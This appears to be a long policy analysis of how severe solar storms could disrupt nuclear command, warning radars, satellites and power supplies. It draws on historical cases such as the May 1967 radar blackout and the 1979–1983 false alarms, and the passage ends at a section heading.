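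No published test appears to cover all these links in a severe storm, so the effects in the table are inferred from what is publicly known about the architecture and from the physics of each signal.

| Part of the system | Likely effect of a severe storm | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared warning satellites | False spots from particles hitting the detectors; possible faults from charging | Several satellites; radiation-resistant parts |
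| Warning radars | Noise when a beam points near the Sun; stray echoes from aurora | Several sites; comparison with satellites |
| Hardened communications satellites | Little effect on the signal; possible faults in the satellite | Very high frequencies; several satellites |
| HF radio | Blackouts lasting minutes to days | Other frequencies and other types of link |
| VLF broadcasts to submarines | Changes in strength and timing, but rarely complete loss | Several transmitters; relay aircraft |
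| Land lines and undersea cables | Loss of electricity at stations along the route | Generators; alternative routes |
| Airborne command posts | Loss of some radio and navigation signals | Several types of radio; power from the engines |

The hardened satellites are the strongest link for sending an order through the ionosphere because they transmit to the ground at about 20 GHz. A flare that weakened a 5 MHz signal by 40 decibels would weaken a 20 GHz signal by only a few millionths of a decibel. VLF waves are also resilient because they travel between the ground and the lower edge of the ionosphere, which a flare shifts but does not remove.

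### Survivable and endurable warning

In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) examined a redacted 2011 STRATCOM instruction on missile warning. Newer rules may have replaced it, but Hayes argues that the main design still applies.

The instruction distinguishes survivable from endurable parts of the warning system. Survivable parts must provide accurate, continuous warning until an enemy physically destroys them, although their messages may arrive late. Endurable parts must keep working through every phase of a war, with a gradual and predictable loss of performance.

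In peacetime, most warning data travels along a fast path that is not survivable. The same messages also travel along a slower, survivable path, and a computer discards the duplicates. If a storm cut the fast path, warnings should still arrive, but later. Operators can also report by voice if the data lines or central computers fail. The instruction also covers the loss of both main sites that process data from the infrared satellites, though censors removed much of the detail from the released copy.

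Ordinary faults have disrupted even the centre of this system. Hayes recounts that burst water pipes at STRATCOM's headquarters in December 2010 and January 2011 caused major outages and displaced staff for several days. The building had three chillers and no spare, so if one stopped, staff had to start shutting down computers. STRATCOM moved to a new command centre in 2018, and a flood covered much of the surrounding base the following year. A long blackout caused by a solar storm would put similar strain on cooling and water supplies.

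### Whether two kinds of sensor are enough

Missile-warning crews have to distinguish a launch or nuclear explosion from background noise. The STRATCOM instruction gives "Aurora, solar glare, interference" as examples. A solar radio burst would be one kind of interference, although the instruction doesn't specify interference from the Sun. Operators can make the system less sensitive to reduce false reports, at the risk of missing real events, but according to the instruction, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

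The main safeguard is dual phenomenology. As Saltini and colleagues explain, the American system raises an alert only if at least two different and independent sensor systems detect a threat.

This works best when the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose that in an ordinary hour each type of sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false detection. The chance that both have one is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Now suppose that a storm raises each chance to one in ten, and that one hour in a thousand is stormy. The chance of a double error in any given hour is then

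0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million. An engineer who multiplied the two sensors' average error rates would get about 1.2 in a million, which is nine times too low. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with any disturbance that affects both sensors. Aurora is a plausible example, because it gives off light that a satellite can detect and its ionised gas can reflect radar pulses.

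Even so, false detections by satellites and radar would look like an attack only if they matched. The radar track would have to fit the place and time of the apparent launch that the satellites detected, and follow a path that a missile could fly. Noise is very unlikely to produce such a match, so dual phenomenology, which requires two different kinds of sensor to detect an attack, should protect well against mistaking a storm for a missile attack.

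Overlapping sensor systems offer limited protection against a storm that blinds one of them. STRATCOM rates a sensor system green, its best rating, when it covers at least 75% of the threat area. Two green systems could therefore overlap in as little as half of that area, and any further loss of coverage would reduce the overlap. One disturbance can also affect several radars at once. In May 1967, a solar event disrupted all three sites of the northern missile-warning network, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2016).

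When a solar storm blinds radars, commanders have to decide why they failed. The radars can't show whether missiles are coming, and an enemy might also blind them just before an attack. A satellite that detects no launches offers some reassurance, but it can't show why the radars failed, so commanders also need information about the Sun to judge whether a solar storm is the cause.

Errors can also arise after the sensors have collected their data. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes false warnings of Soviet attack caused by a training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980. Both led to a heightened alert. Staff can expose such an error by checking directly with the sensor sites, but only if they can reach them.

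Regional warning of shorter-range missiles relies on the same infrared satellites as strategic warning, but its rules are looser because the missiles arrive so quickly. Under the 2011 instruction, regional commanders accept more false reports in return for speed. In peacetime, an operator has to take two actions to release a warning, but in a crisis the site commander can reduce this to one. A false report caused by a storm would therefore be more likely to be released as a warning at the regional level, especially when tensions were already high.

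### What protection against a nuclear pulse is worth

The best reason to expect nuclear command to survive a solar storm is that its designers prepared for a worse threat, the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon exploded high above Earth. Engineers divide this pulse into three parts. E1 lasts less than a microsecond and can reach about 50,000 volts per metre. E2 resembles the pulse from lightning. E3 disturbs Earth's magnetic field for seconds to minutes and drives currents through long power lines, much as a geomagnetic storm does.

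A solar storm has no equivalent of E1 or E2. A severe storm might produce a geoelectric field of 10 volts per kilometre, which puts 0.01 volts across a one-metre wire. E1 could put up to about 50,000 volts across the same wire and destroy the electronics connected to it.

In *The Sun as a Non-state Actor*, Kabat (2010), a US Air Force officer writing at the Naval War College, quotes a US commission that compared the currents from the most effective pulses with those "expected to arise in the largest geomagnetic storm ever observed". This supports the comparison with E3. The paper also suggests that an extreme storm could match many of the electromagnetic effects of a global nuclear attack. That overstates the danger to computers and radios, because a storm lacks the fast pulse that would damage them directly.

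Shielded rooms, filters and surge protectors that can stop E1, the fast first pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, should easily handle the voltages a solar storm induces in local wiring. But they don't protect the public grid outside the building, and they can't keep solar noise out of a receiver if the noise is on the same frequency as the signal. Radios designed to work through an ionosphere disturbed by nuclear explosions are the most likely to keep working during a solar storm.

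Hayes notes in the 2021 survey that some American links are hardened against an electromagnetic pulse, but many are not. The Department of Defense expects nuclear effects to interrupt some of them for minutes to hours. According to Cortino and Murphy, experts often question whether even the hardened systems would survive. But many of those doubts concern physical attack as well as the pulse, and a solar storm would disrupt radio without destroying command posts or antennas.

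### Military bases and the civil grid

The Atlantic Council's *Dissolving the Fence* (2025) describes the civilian grid as the primary source of power for military installations in the continental United States. In 2008, the Department of Defense identified 34 installations whose work would suffer severely in a blackout. A year later, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that 31 of them relied mainly on commercial power.

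This dependence is partly the result of policy. Kabat cites 2009 testimony to Congress that much of America's defence infrastructure had its own power sources fifteen years earlier, before privatisation. *Sun-Burned* (Stebbins, 2013), a thesis by an Air Force weather officer, names reliance on an ageing grid as one of the three main reasons that space weather threatens US national security. The other two are dependence on satellites and on an economy built on the assumption of uninterrupted power.

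Yousef's *Integrating Backup Generators as a Virtual Power Plant* says that backup generators perform well in short outages, but that most bases run them separately, with little coordination. If one fails, a working generator elsewhere on the base may be unable to take over. The Association of Defense Communities (2024) calls on-site backup power "critical but insufficient".

Stored fuel limits how long a base can run on backup generators. A diesel generator supplying one megawatt burns roughly 270 litres an hour, so a full 40,000-litre tank would last about six days. Halving the load would nearly double that. Without a delivery, a base with such a tank could outlast a voltage collapse of a day or two, but not a blackout of several weeks. Governments rarely publish how much fuel their most important command posts hold.

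According to the Atlantic Council, no federal law, regulation or state utility code requires utilities to restore power to military bases before ordinary customers, though a utility could choose to do so. Santos (2026), in *The Hidden Security Challenge*, argues that state energy policy does not systematically consider defence needs, even though states have an increasingly important role.

A base that loses power may be unable to maintain aircraft, house staff or support a relief operation, but the outage wouldn't necessarily stop a president from giving a nuclear order. Power failures would probably affect conventional forces and disaster response long before any loss of nuclear control.

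### Commercial satellites and precise time

The armed forces also use networks they don't own. Cortino and Murphy note that American NC3 combines government and commercial infrastructure, from simple phone lines to highly classified links. It also increasingly relies on internet-like networks, which may not have been exposed to every kind of disruption they could face. Commercial satellites add capacity and alternative routes, but they may have less protection against radiation than hardened military satellites.

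Military satellites can fail too. Kabat reports that during the storms of late 2003, the Department of Defense lost satellite operations over areas of high interest for 29 hours because three spacecraft had malfunctioned or been shut down by their operators.

Satellite navigation systems also provide precise time. Communications networks use their signals to synchronize equipment, and power companies use them to compare measurements from distant parts of the grid. The extra 16 metres of range error that a storm can cause corresponds to a timing error of about 50 billionths of a second. Most of these users can tolerate that, but losing the signal altogether is a bigger problem.

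A receiver that loses the satellite signal can use its own clock. If the clock runs fast or slow by a fraction r, its error after t seconds is r × t seconds. Some mobile networks need their base stations to stay within about 1.5 microseconds of the correct time. A clock with an error of one part in 10 billion would reach that limit in about four hours, and a clock ten times more accurate would reach it in about 42 hours. Good backup clocks should therefore cover the intermittent interruptions typical of a storm. Cheap ones may not, and operators can be unaware of this weakness until the signal is lost for long enough.

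### Keeping a government working

Continuity of government plans aim to preserve lawful authority and essential functions through a disaster. They typically specify who takes over if a leader is dead or unreachable, where officials should go and how they will communicate. American tools for this include the E-4B aircraft. Russia has underground command posts, and China set up an emergency command centre in 1986 to keep its government working under attack, according to the 2021 survey by Hayes.

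Plans for moving leaders to safety can be hard to carry out. Hays recounts that surprise evacuation drills at the White House under President Carter exposed weaknesses in the procedures.

Many continuity plans also assume that an enemy will destroy a particular place, so they move leaders somewhere else. A solar storm can degrade power and communications over a much wider area while leaving the capital intact. Moving leaders to a bunker then helps only if it has better communications and more fuel than the capital. During a military crisis, the move could increase the danger because an adversary might see it as preparation for war.

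Regional and city governments usually have fewer alternatives. They rely heavily on public phone and internet networks, local radio and whatever generators their emergency centres have. Local radio doesn't need the ionosphere to carry its signals, so it should mostly keep working through the storm itself. But its relay stations need electricity, and their batteries may last only hours. A national government could therefore keep its own communications and still lose contact with the officials who distribute water and fuel. This seems more likely than the loss of nuclear command, though there is much less public evidence about how well local systems would keep working.

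### Always, never and delegated authority

Nuclear command needs both positive control, meaning the weapons always work when the president gives a valid order, and negative control, meaning they never work otherwise. Extra codes and checks make unauthorised use less likely, but they also add steps that can fail when a valid order has to get through.

Under a fail-safe arrangement, forces that lose contact with their leaders and receive no order do nothing. That is the right response to a solar storm, but an enemy could exploit it by destroying the leadership first. A fail-deadly arrangement ensures retaliation even if the leaders are dead, by giving commanders authority in advance or automating part of the process. This makes a surprise attack less attractive, but it also makes it more dangerous to mistake a communications failure for an attack.

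In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised some US commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him in time. According to Hays, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 raised fears that the president was losing operational control, and these fears encouraged tighter civilian oversight and the use of coded locks on nuclear weapons.

A commander with delegated authority has to judge what silence means. Let a be the chance of an attack before contact is lost, s the chance that an attack would cut contact, and f the chance of losing contact without an attack. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an attack has occurred, given silence, is

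a·s / [a·s + (1 − a)·f]

Suppose that in a crisis the probability of an attack, a, is 0.001, and the probability that an attack would cut contact, s, is 0.5. If the probability of losing contact without an attack, f, is 0.00001, silence implies a 98% chance of attack. If a severe storm raises f to 0.1, that chance falls to 0.5%. With these illustrative values, a commander who didn't know about the storm would greatly overestimate the chance of attack. A space weather warning delivered before the links fail could therefore be more useful than another backup radio.

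Rules can reduce the danger further by requiring evidence of nuclear explosions as well as a loss of contact. A storm can cut communications, but it doesn't produce the blast, heat and radiation of a bomb.

### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

Much less is publicly known about the command systems of other nuclear states. The fullest comparison here is Hayes's 2021 survey, parts of which may be out of date.

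Russia has some of the longest distances to cover, with forces spread over eleven time zones. During the Cold War, Moscow relied mainly on long-distance HF radio, supplemented by satellites, and also had cables and microwave links. HF paths across the far north are particularly vulnerable to solar protons. If Russia still depends on these paths, a storm could disrupt its communications more than those of a country at lower latitudes.

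Russia's warning system has had long gaps. Its old satellites had stopped working completely by 2014, leaving only ageing radars. It has since introduced new radars and satellites, but Hayes notes that experts contracted to build the system admitted it was still prone to errors. Russian command is also highly centralised, which may allow a mistake at the top to spread quickly.

Russia reportedly also has an automated launch system for use if an enemy destroys its command posts. Public accounts generally describe it as checking for signs of nuclear explosions as well as lost communications. If those accounts are right, a solar storm alone should not trigger it.

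China has traditionally planned to retaliate only after absorbing a nuclear attack, which gives its leaders more time to find out why a sensor or link has failed. If China moved towards launching on warning of an attack, it would lose some of the safety this delay provides. In 2021, Hayes wrote that China had three large warning radars but no satellites for detecting missile launches, although it was probably developing them. China began laying extensive fibre-optic cable for military communications in the 1990s and also uses microwave links and satellites. Its conventional and nuclear forces share communications, so one fault could affect both.

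India and Pakistan have less time to respond to an attack because missiles can cross the short distance between them in minutes. Saltini and colleagues note that both countries keep their command hubs close to their political centres, which raises concerns about single points of failure. A blackout in one region could therefore affect both political leaders and nuclear command.

India probably uses fibre-optic cable, microwave and radio for its nuclear links, which a former government adviser has described as redundant and radiation-hardened. Almost no public evidence shows how they would perform. Officials and researchers say Pakistan also has several backups, but one older assessment warned that fragile equipment and the cost of full redundancy left its connections uncertain during an escalating conflict.

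Hayes's greatest concern about Pakistan is that mobile missiles and short-range nuclear weapons near the Indian border could lead it to give local commanders authority to use them early. A storm during a crisis might then cut off officers who already had permission to fire. India and Pakistan are far enough south that a storm would probably damage their grids less than Russia's or Canada's, but disturbances near the magnetic equator could still interrupt satellite links.

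### Hotlines that could survive an outage

If one government's radars fail, a quick message from the other side might prevent a misunderstanding. The United States and the Soviet Union created their hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in 1987 they added centres for reducing nuclear risk. Hays writes that many such arrangements had decayed by the 2000s.

In 2020 the Nautilus Institute and two partner organisations proposed a crisis link called CATALINK. It would add to existing hotlines and connect governments that don't have one. The design aims for "radical simplicity", with as few components as possible, because simple equipment is easier to inspect and has fewer ways to fail.

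The Institute for Security and Technology, which now leads the project, describes a system with three parts. Leaders would write text messages on a small dedicated device called the Puck. Software called the Broker would choose a route, and a permanently active mesh network would relay the message over several radio bands or other channels. Each station in the mesh can pass messages to several others, so losing one station does not necessarily break the connection.

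This design suits a solar storm better than a single satellite or cable link would. A storm affects some frequencies much more than others, so some channels may work when others don't. Short text messages also need far less capacity than a video call and can get through on a weak signal. But different channels help only if the relay stations have power, so each station would need enough batteries or fuel for the length of outage it is meant to survive.

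The project is still developing. Switzerland and Germany have agreed to support it through 2027, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The institute's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) reports that diplomats and technical experts met in Geneva in February 2026 for a workshop and exercise on nuclear crisis communications. Rival governments would still have to install the system, keep it staffed, and trust it enough to believe a message saying the Sun had blinded radars, even though an attacker might send the same message. Independent space weather data would make such a message much easier to believe.

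## The May 1967 storm and American nuclear forces

On 23 May 1967, radio noise from the Sun swamped the American radars that scanned the Arctic for Soviet missiles, and some officers thought the Soviet Union was jamming them. This is the best-documented case of a solar storm misleading nuclear forces. Delores Knipp, a space physicist and retired Air Force officer, and ten colleagues gave the first full public account in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*. Measurements from the day leave little doubt about what the Sun did, but it is much less certain how close the United States came to launching its bombers.

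### Bombers on alert and radars in the far north

Strategic Air Command (SAC) controlled the American nuclear bombers. At the peak of the Cold War, a third of them were on alert at any time, and SAC also kept nuclear-armed aircraft in the air. Crews drilled for a scramble in stages, running to their aircraft, starting the engines, taxiing and, very rarely, taking off. SAC spoke to aircraft in flight mainly by HF radio, which a solar flare can block.

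A scramble was meant to get bombers off the ground before missiles could destroy them. Warning came from the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which had radars at three sites in Alaska, Greenland and Yorkshire. The radars operated at 440 MHz and gave about 15 minutes' notice of an attack. NORAD had accepted a major upgrade to the system as fully operational only on 15 May, eight days before the burst.

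Officers had few other ways to check for missiles. The first operational infrared warning satellites did not reach orbit until 1970. Over-the-horizon radars were coming into use, but they relied on the ionosphere to carry their signals, so a flare could disturb them too.

May 1967 was also a tense month. Fighting was intensifying around the demilitarised zone in Vietnam, and war broke out between Israel and its neighbours less than two weeks after the storm.

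The Air Force had people watching the Sun, partly because solar noise and aurora had interfered with some of NORAD's radars. Its solar forecast centre opened in autumn 1965 with one forecaster and one observer. It soon moved into NORAD's underground complex at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where forecasters worked around the clock beside the officers they advised. By May 1967 they were receiving reports from four observatories in the United States and one each in Greece and the Philippines.

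### Three flares in one afternoon

By 23 May 1967, a large and unusually active group of sunspots had been in view for about five days. Pratt (2017), in *Benchmarks*, recounts that Lee Snyder, the forecaster on duty, warned at that morning's briefing that the group could interfere with communications. The group then produced three flares, whose X-rays peaked at 18:17, 18:46 and 19:53 universal time. The second was the strongest in X-rays, at X6, but the third, an X2, came with by far the largest radio burst.

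The burst reached 373,000 solar flux units at 606 MHz (one unit is 10⁻²² watts per square metre per hertz). No observatory was measuring at 440 MHz, the radars' frequency, but Knipp and colleagues consider it "virtually certain" that the noise there was extremely high, because it was so strong at nearby frequencies.

A rough calculation shows how much a burst like this could affect a radar. Engineers express the noise an antenna picks up as a temperature. For a source of strength S, this is

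T = S·A / (2k)

where A is the antenna's effective collecting area and k is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose the burst was as strong at 440 MHz as at 606 MHz. An antenna of 100 square metres pointing at the Sun would pick up noise equivalent to about 135 million kelvin, compared with perhaps 500 kelvin for the radar's normal noise. That is a 270,000-fold increase, which would cut the radar's range to about 4% of normal.

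Pointing the beam away from the Sun would only partly solve the problem, because antennas also pick up some signal from the sides and back. Even if the antenna were a thousand times less sensitive in the Sun's direction, its range would fall to about 25% of normal. The area and normal noise level are illustrative, but the calculation shows how one burst could affect radars facing different ways.

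The season made matters worse because in late May the Sun barely sets in the far north and spends many hours low in the sky, where the radars were pointed. Knipp and colleagues calculated that the Sun was visible from all three sites late on 23 May, universal time, and that the Greenland radar was particularly well aligned with it.

### From apparent jamming to a solar explanation

Knipp told CBS News (*Powerful solar storm triggered 1967 military alert*) that the second burst degraded the radio links SAC would use to talk to its aircraft, and the third degraded the warning radars. An officer who did not know the Sun was the cause would therefore have seen communications fail first and then missile warning, much as they might at the start of an attack.

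Commanders regarded full-scale jamming of these radars as a potential act of war. Apparent enemy jamming of radar had already turned out to come from the Sun in the Second World War. But SAC began to prepare additional bombers for launch while NORAD's forecasters were still trying to persuade others that the cause was natural.

In the American Geophysical Union's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016), Snyder recalls a colleague telling him that the NORAD command post wanted to know about any solar activity. He replied, "Yes, half the sun has blown away," and then gave the details more calmly. NORAD also learned that all three radar sites were in sunlight. The interference faded as the Sun's radio emissions did, further evidence that the Sun had caused it.

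Al Buckles was the emergency action controller at SAC's underground command post near Omaha, where he and senior officers were on the telephone with NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre. In his account, published in National Geographic's *How Sun-Watchers Stopped World War III in 1967*, they concluded after about ten minutes that the cause was natural, and nobody called the president. Pratt reports that commanders were confident of the explanation within an hour of the radar blackouts. Both could be right if Buckles's team decided quickly and the rest of the command took longer to accept the explanation.

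The delay seems to have come mainly from knowledge of the solar event not reaching everyone who needed it. According to an Air Force account that Knipp and colleagues quote, the weather service told NORAD about the event in real time, but outside agencies "made uninformed decisions" because they did not know about the solar activity. Knipp told CBS News that information from NORAD and SAC was apparently crossing at the Pentagon. The forecasters had only basic data, which they could send only by telephone and teletype.

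### What the evidence can support

The evidence is much stronger for the solar event than for the military response. This table sorts the main claims by their support.

| Claim | Main evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun produced an exceptional radio burst | Observatory measurements from 23 May | Contemporary records |
| The burst disrupted the three warning radars | Air Force accounts from the early 1980s; participants; calculations of the Sun's position | Later accounts, supported by inference |
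| Officers suspected Soviet jamming | Participants | Later recollection |
| SAC prepared extra bombers | Participants; tributes to the forecasters' commander | Later recollection |
| The extra bombers stayed on the ground | Knipp and colleagues; Buckles | Later recollection |
| The forecasters' explanation led SAC to stand down | Participants; the same tributes | Later recollection and inference |
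| News of the event reached President Johnson | An Air Force reference to decisions at the "highest levels" of government | Inference; Buckles remembers no call |
| War would have been likely without the forecasters | No direct evidence | Inference |

The Air Force account comes from documents written in 1980 and 1982 and appears in Citrone's 1995 conference paper, *USAF Space Weather Support*. The account refers to a "near incident" and to drastic effects on NORAD's warning systems. The passage that Knipp and colleagues quote does not mention bombers, and they write that it "delicately sidesteps" the circumstances.

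The details about bombers come from people who were present or took part in the later analysis, and from online tributes to Colonel C. K. Anderson, who commanded the forecasters and died in 2015. These people were in a position to know. But tributes to a dead colleague are not neutral, and several of the paper's authors had served in the Air Force's space weather organisation, which looks very good in this account.

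Smithsonian magazine's *The Solar Storm That Nearly Set the Cold War Ablaze* attributes the new account to declassified military documents, but Knipp and colleagues describe the documents behind their central quotation as unclassified. They also cite no log or order from a bomber base. Pratt reports that scientists had mentioned the storm or used its data in more than 70 studies and technical notes. No detailed accounts exist of how each base responded, though some crews may have gone as far as the runway.

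A later alarm is better documented. The White House note *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on 6 June, records that some SAC crews had scrambled and started their engines that afternoon. A similar note from May 1967 would settle much of the uncertainty about the bombers.

### Whether it nearly led to war

Journalists did not originate the claim that the storm nearly caused a war. The abstract of Knipp and colleagues' paper calls the storm "nearly one with ultimate societal impact", and the American Geophysical Union's press release had "brink of war" in its headline. The paper's main text is more measured, concluding that timely information turned "a grave situation into a manageable one" and that bombers were in position to take off but did not.

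Knipp was also cautious in interviews. She told CBS News that she did not know whether the country had been "on the verge" or whether "cooler heads" had prevailed all along. In Gizmodo's *A Solar Flare Almost Sparked a Nuclear War in 1967*, she called it a near miss and said she was "pretty certain" that the aircraft did not launch. On whether war had been imminent, she said only that people were making decisions over tens of minutes to hours and that the right information arrived in time.

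Some retellings go further. Astronomy's *May 23, 1967* says the military interpreted the interference as an incoming Soviet attack. Knipp and colleagues write that officers interpreted it as jamming. Jamming could have been preparation for an attack, but it is not the same as detecting missiles, and the difference affects how far commanders were likely to go.

Knipp and colleagues argue that a mass take-off would have been provocative and hard to reverse. They write that SAC trained its crews to complete their mission unless clearly recalled, and that the storm was disrupting the radio frequencies needed to recall them. But under SAC's positive control procedure, bombers that took off on warning flew to an assigned point and turned back unless they received a coded order to attack. If crews followed this procedure, they should have returned home even in a radio blackout. The greater danger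 was probably that Soviet commanders would see the bombers take off and ready their own forces.

For a war to start, SAC would still have had to launch the bombers, and then either an American leader would have had to order an attack or the Soviet Union would have had to respond with force. Buckles's account suggests that the officers at SAC resolved the problem before any of this was close to happening. The evidence indicates that there was a false alarm and that it probably put extra nuclear bombers on a higher state of readiness, but it is not strong enough to claim confidently that the forecasters prevented a nuclear war.

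### The geomagnetic storm came later

The false alarm was over well before the geomagnetic storm began. Solar protons began blocking HF radio near the North Pole at 23:30 universal time on 23 May. The cloud from the main flares took about 40 hours to arrive, and the storm that followed on 25 and 26 May reached a Dst of −387 nT, with aurora as far south as New Mexico. Polar communication outages continued on and off for more than a week.

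The upper atmosphere also expanded. An Air Force satellite launched on 22 May carried an instrument for measuring drag, and by 26 May the highest point of its orbit had dropped from 403 to 296 km. Knipp and colleagues say such measurements help explain why NORAD had trouble tracking satellites during the storm.

Yet they found no records of significant geomagnetically induced currents. They link this to the cloud's relatively slow arrival, which made the storm less abrupt than the worst ones. Few utilities were looking for such currents in 1967, so some may have gone unrecorded, but there were no known blackouts. A storm can therefore confuse nuclear forces without noticeably damaging a power grid.

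NOAA's present scales would also have been a poor guide to the danger on 23 May. The flare would rate R3 and the particle storm S3, both two levels below the top. Only the geomagnetic storm would reach level 5, and it arrived two days after the alarm. The radio burst that caused the trouble would have no rating, because interference depends so much on the system affected.

No forecast could have given the exact time of the burst, since it arrived as soon as anyone could see the flare. At the morning briefing, Snyder could only tell officers that interference was possible. A fast, credible explanation helped most once the radars failed, and it came from forecasters who already worked in the same complex and had routinely briefed NORAD before the crisis.

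### A larger forecasting service

The Air Force had begun testing solar forecasts in 1962 and making regular predictions in 1964. The events of May 1967 drew considerable attention at the Pentagon, and the forecasting service grew quickly afterwards. Within months it had a formal section for the ionosphere, which first served an over-the-horizon radar system. In late 1968 the Air Force announced a plan to combine its monitoring in a Space Environment Support System, and ionospheric forecasting became a 24-hour operation in 1969.

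In 1973, the forecast centre moved to Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, SAC's headquarters, where it had more computing power but was no longer inside NORAD's complex. The Air Force opened a new centre in Colorado in 1992. By 2004, all military aircrews had to receive a space weather briefing before flying, and senior Pentagon leaders received one daily, according to *Space weather and military operations* (Stickford, 2004).

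The Soviet Union may have responded too. Alexei Pevtsov, a solar physicist at the US National Solar Observatory, told Knipp that Soviet funding for solar research rose sharply after the storm. This account is second-hand, and it doesn't show whether Soviet forces also had a false alarm.

### Computer faults in 1979 and 1980

The Sun did not cause the next well-known American alarms. On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack sent data to NORAD's live warning display. Screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the warning satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles and cancelled the alert within minutes.

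On 3 June 1980, displays showed two missiles, then none, then 200, and the numbers differed between command posts. SAC crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The sensors again showed nothing unusual. A similar false alarm followed on 6 June as NORAD tried to reproduce the fault. Engineers blamed a 46-cent computer chip, although the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) includes a memo in which the defence secretary told President Carter that the suspect circuit could not be made to fail again in tests.

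Recollections of these alarms need records to support them, as one famous story shows. The former CIA director Robert Gates wrote in a memoir that an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning in November 1979 with news of a Soviet attack. But Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, puts that alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The alarm of 3 June 1980 did come in the early morning, so Gates or Brzezinski may have merged the two events. The accounts of May 1967 emerged even longer after the event.

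In both years the computers were at fault and the sensors still worked, so officers could use the sensors to rule out an attack. In 1967 the radars themselves had failed, so officers needed an explanation from outside the warning system.

The political setting also differed. Tensions were low in November 1979, which made officers more sceptical of the warning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if the alarm had come during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. A solar burst could easily coincide with a crisis, as the 1967 burst nearly did with the war in the Middle East.

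### Sunlight on clouds in 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported five missile launches from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite control centre, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

The likely cause was ordinary sunlight, not a solar storm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite on watch, a missile base in Montana and the Sun were almost exactly in line. High clouds could then have acted like mirrors, reflecting enough infrared light to look like a missile's exhaust. The Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce background light, but in this rare alignment the angle increased it. Forden and colleagues present this as a reconstruction, since they had no direct evidence of the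 clouds.

Unlike the 1967 alarm, this one positively indicated missiles. Petrov could not immediately confirm or refute it with ground radars, which would detect warheads only later in their flight. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping another satellite over the Atlantic to provide a second viewing angle. Two satellites in different places are unlikely to pick up the same reflection at once, but both detect infrared light, so the arrangement falls short of dual phenomenology.

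Petrov's judgement was sound, but a satellite warning alone would probably have led at most to preparations for a launch. Several higher command posts would have reviewed the alarm, and Soviet plans at the time called for retaliation after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Popular accounts often credit him with preventing a nuclear war, which probably overstates his role.

### What could still happen today

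The Sun can still mislead a warning radar. On 15 July 2002, an X3 flare produced several strong radio bursts, and a NORAD radar site reported that it had "painted multiple inbounds", meaning that it had detected incoming objects. Knipp and colleagues attribute these false detections to radio interference. They were in one way a more dangerous error than apparent jamming, because the radar showed targets where there were none. Air Force forecasters had issued a warning based on the flare, and there is no public sign that forces went on alert.

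A larger burst in December 2006 exceeded a million solar flux units at the main GPS frequency, about twelve times the level recorded near that frequency in 1967. Knipp and colleagues think the 1967 burst would probably not have seriously disrupted GPS if GPS had existed then. The 2006 burst disrupted GPS receivers, and one radar site also reported an effect.

American officers now have much better ways to recognise such an event. Infrared satellites do not depend on the radar frequencies that a burst can fill with noise, and spacecraft monitor the Sun continuously. The Air Force's solar radio network measures at 410 and 610 MHz, on either side of the frequency the warning radars used in 1967, so a forecaster today would have more direct evidence than Snyder did.

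Other conditions have changed less. Warning radars in the far north still face a low Sun for much of the summer, and jamming them would still be a plausible first move in an attack. Commanders would still have only minutes to decide. Forecasters would also have to reach every command that might react. They failed to do this at first in 1967, when SAC was preparing bombers after NORAD had received word of the solar flare.

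## What other storms did to governments, armed forces and grids

Solar storms interrupted long-distance messages more than a century before they disrupted warning radars in 1967. No storm is known to have left a government unable to command. But every storm of the satellite age has been weaker than those of 1859 and 1921, and armed forces don't publish everything that goes wrong.

### The telegraph in 1859

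The storms of 1859 disrupted a significant part of the world's telegraph network, which had about 200,000 km of line, and left many lines unusable for eight hours or more, according to Green and Boardsen (2005) in *Duration and Extent of the Great Auroral Storm of 1859*. The storms came in two bursts, on 28–29 August and 2–3 September. Much of the trouble that operators described came in the first, although the second is more famous. Prescott wrote in *History, Theory and Practice of the Electric Telegraph* that even twelve-mile circuits were difficult to work on 28 August.

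A telegraph line was a single wire, with the earth completing the circuit. The voltage a storm induced along the line could cancel or exceed the batteries' voltage, and it changed direction every few minutes. Space Weather Canada's *Chronology of effects* collects the operators' reports. Brussels lost contact with Paris, London and Berlin around midnight on 28 August and regained most of its lines by 1:30. The undersea line to Dover took two hours longer and needed nearly double the usual battery power. On one Canadian line, skilled operators worked from 8 p.m. to 1 a.m. to send about 400 words of news, then gave up for the night.

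Some links kept working. On 28 August Philadelphia had trouble on all four of its wires to New York, but its lines south to Baltimore and Washington were unaffected. On 2 September operators in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh disconnected their batteries and exchanged messages using only the current from the storm, for 30 to 90 seconds at a time.

The 1859 storm hardly tested governments' ability to command, because they still did most of their business by letter and the post was unaffected. On 31 October 1903, a less famous storm almost completely interrupted telegraph communication for several hours in Britain, France, the United States and elsewhere.

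### Burnt switchboards in 1921

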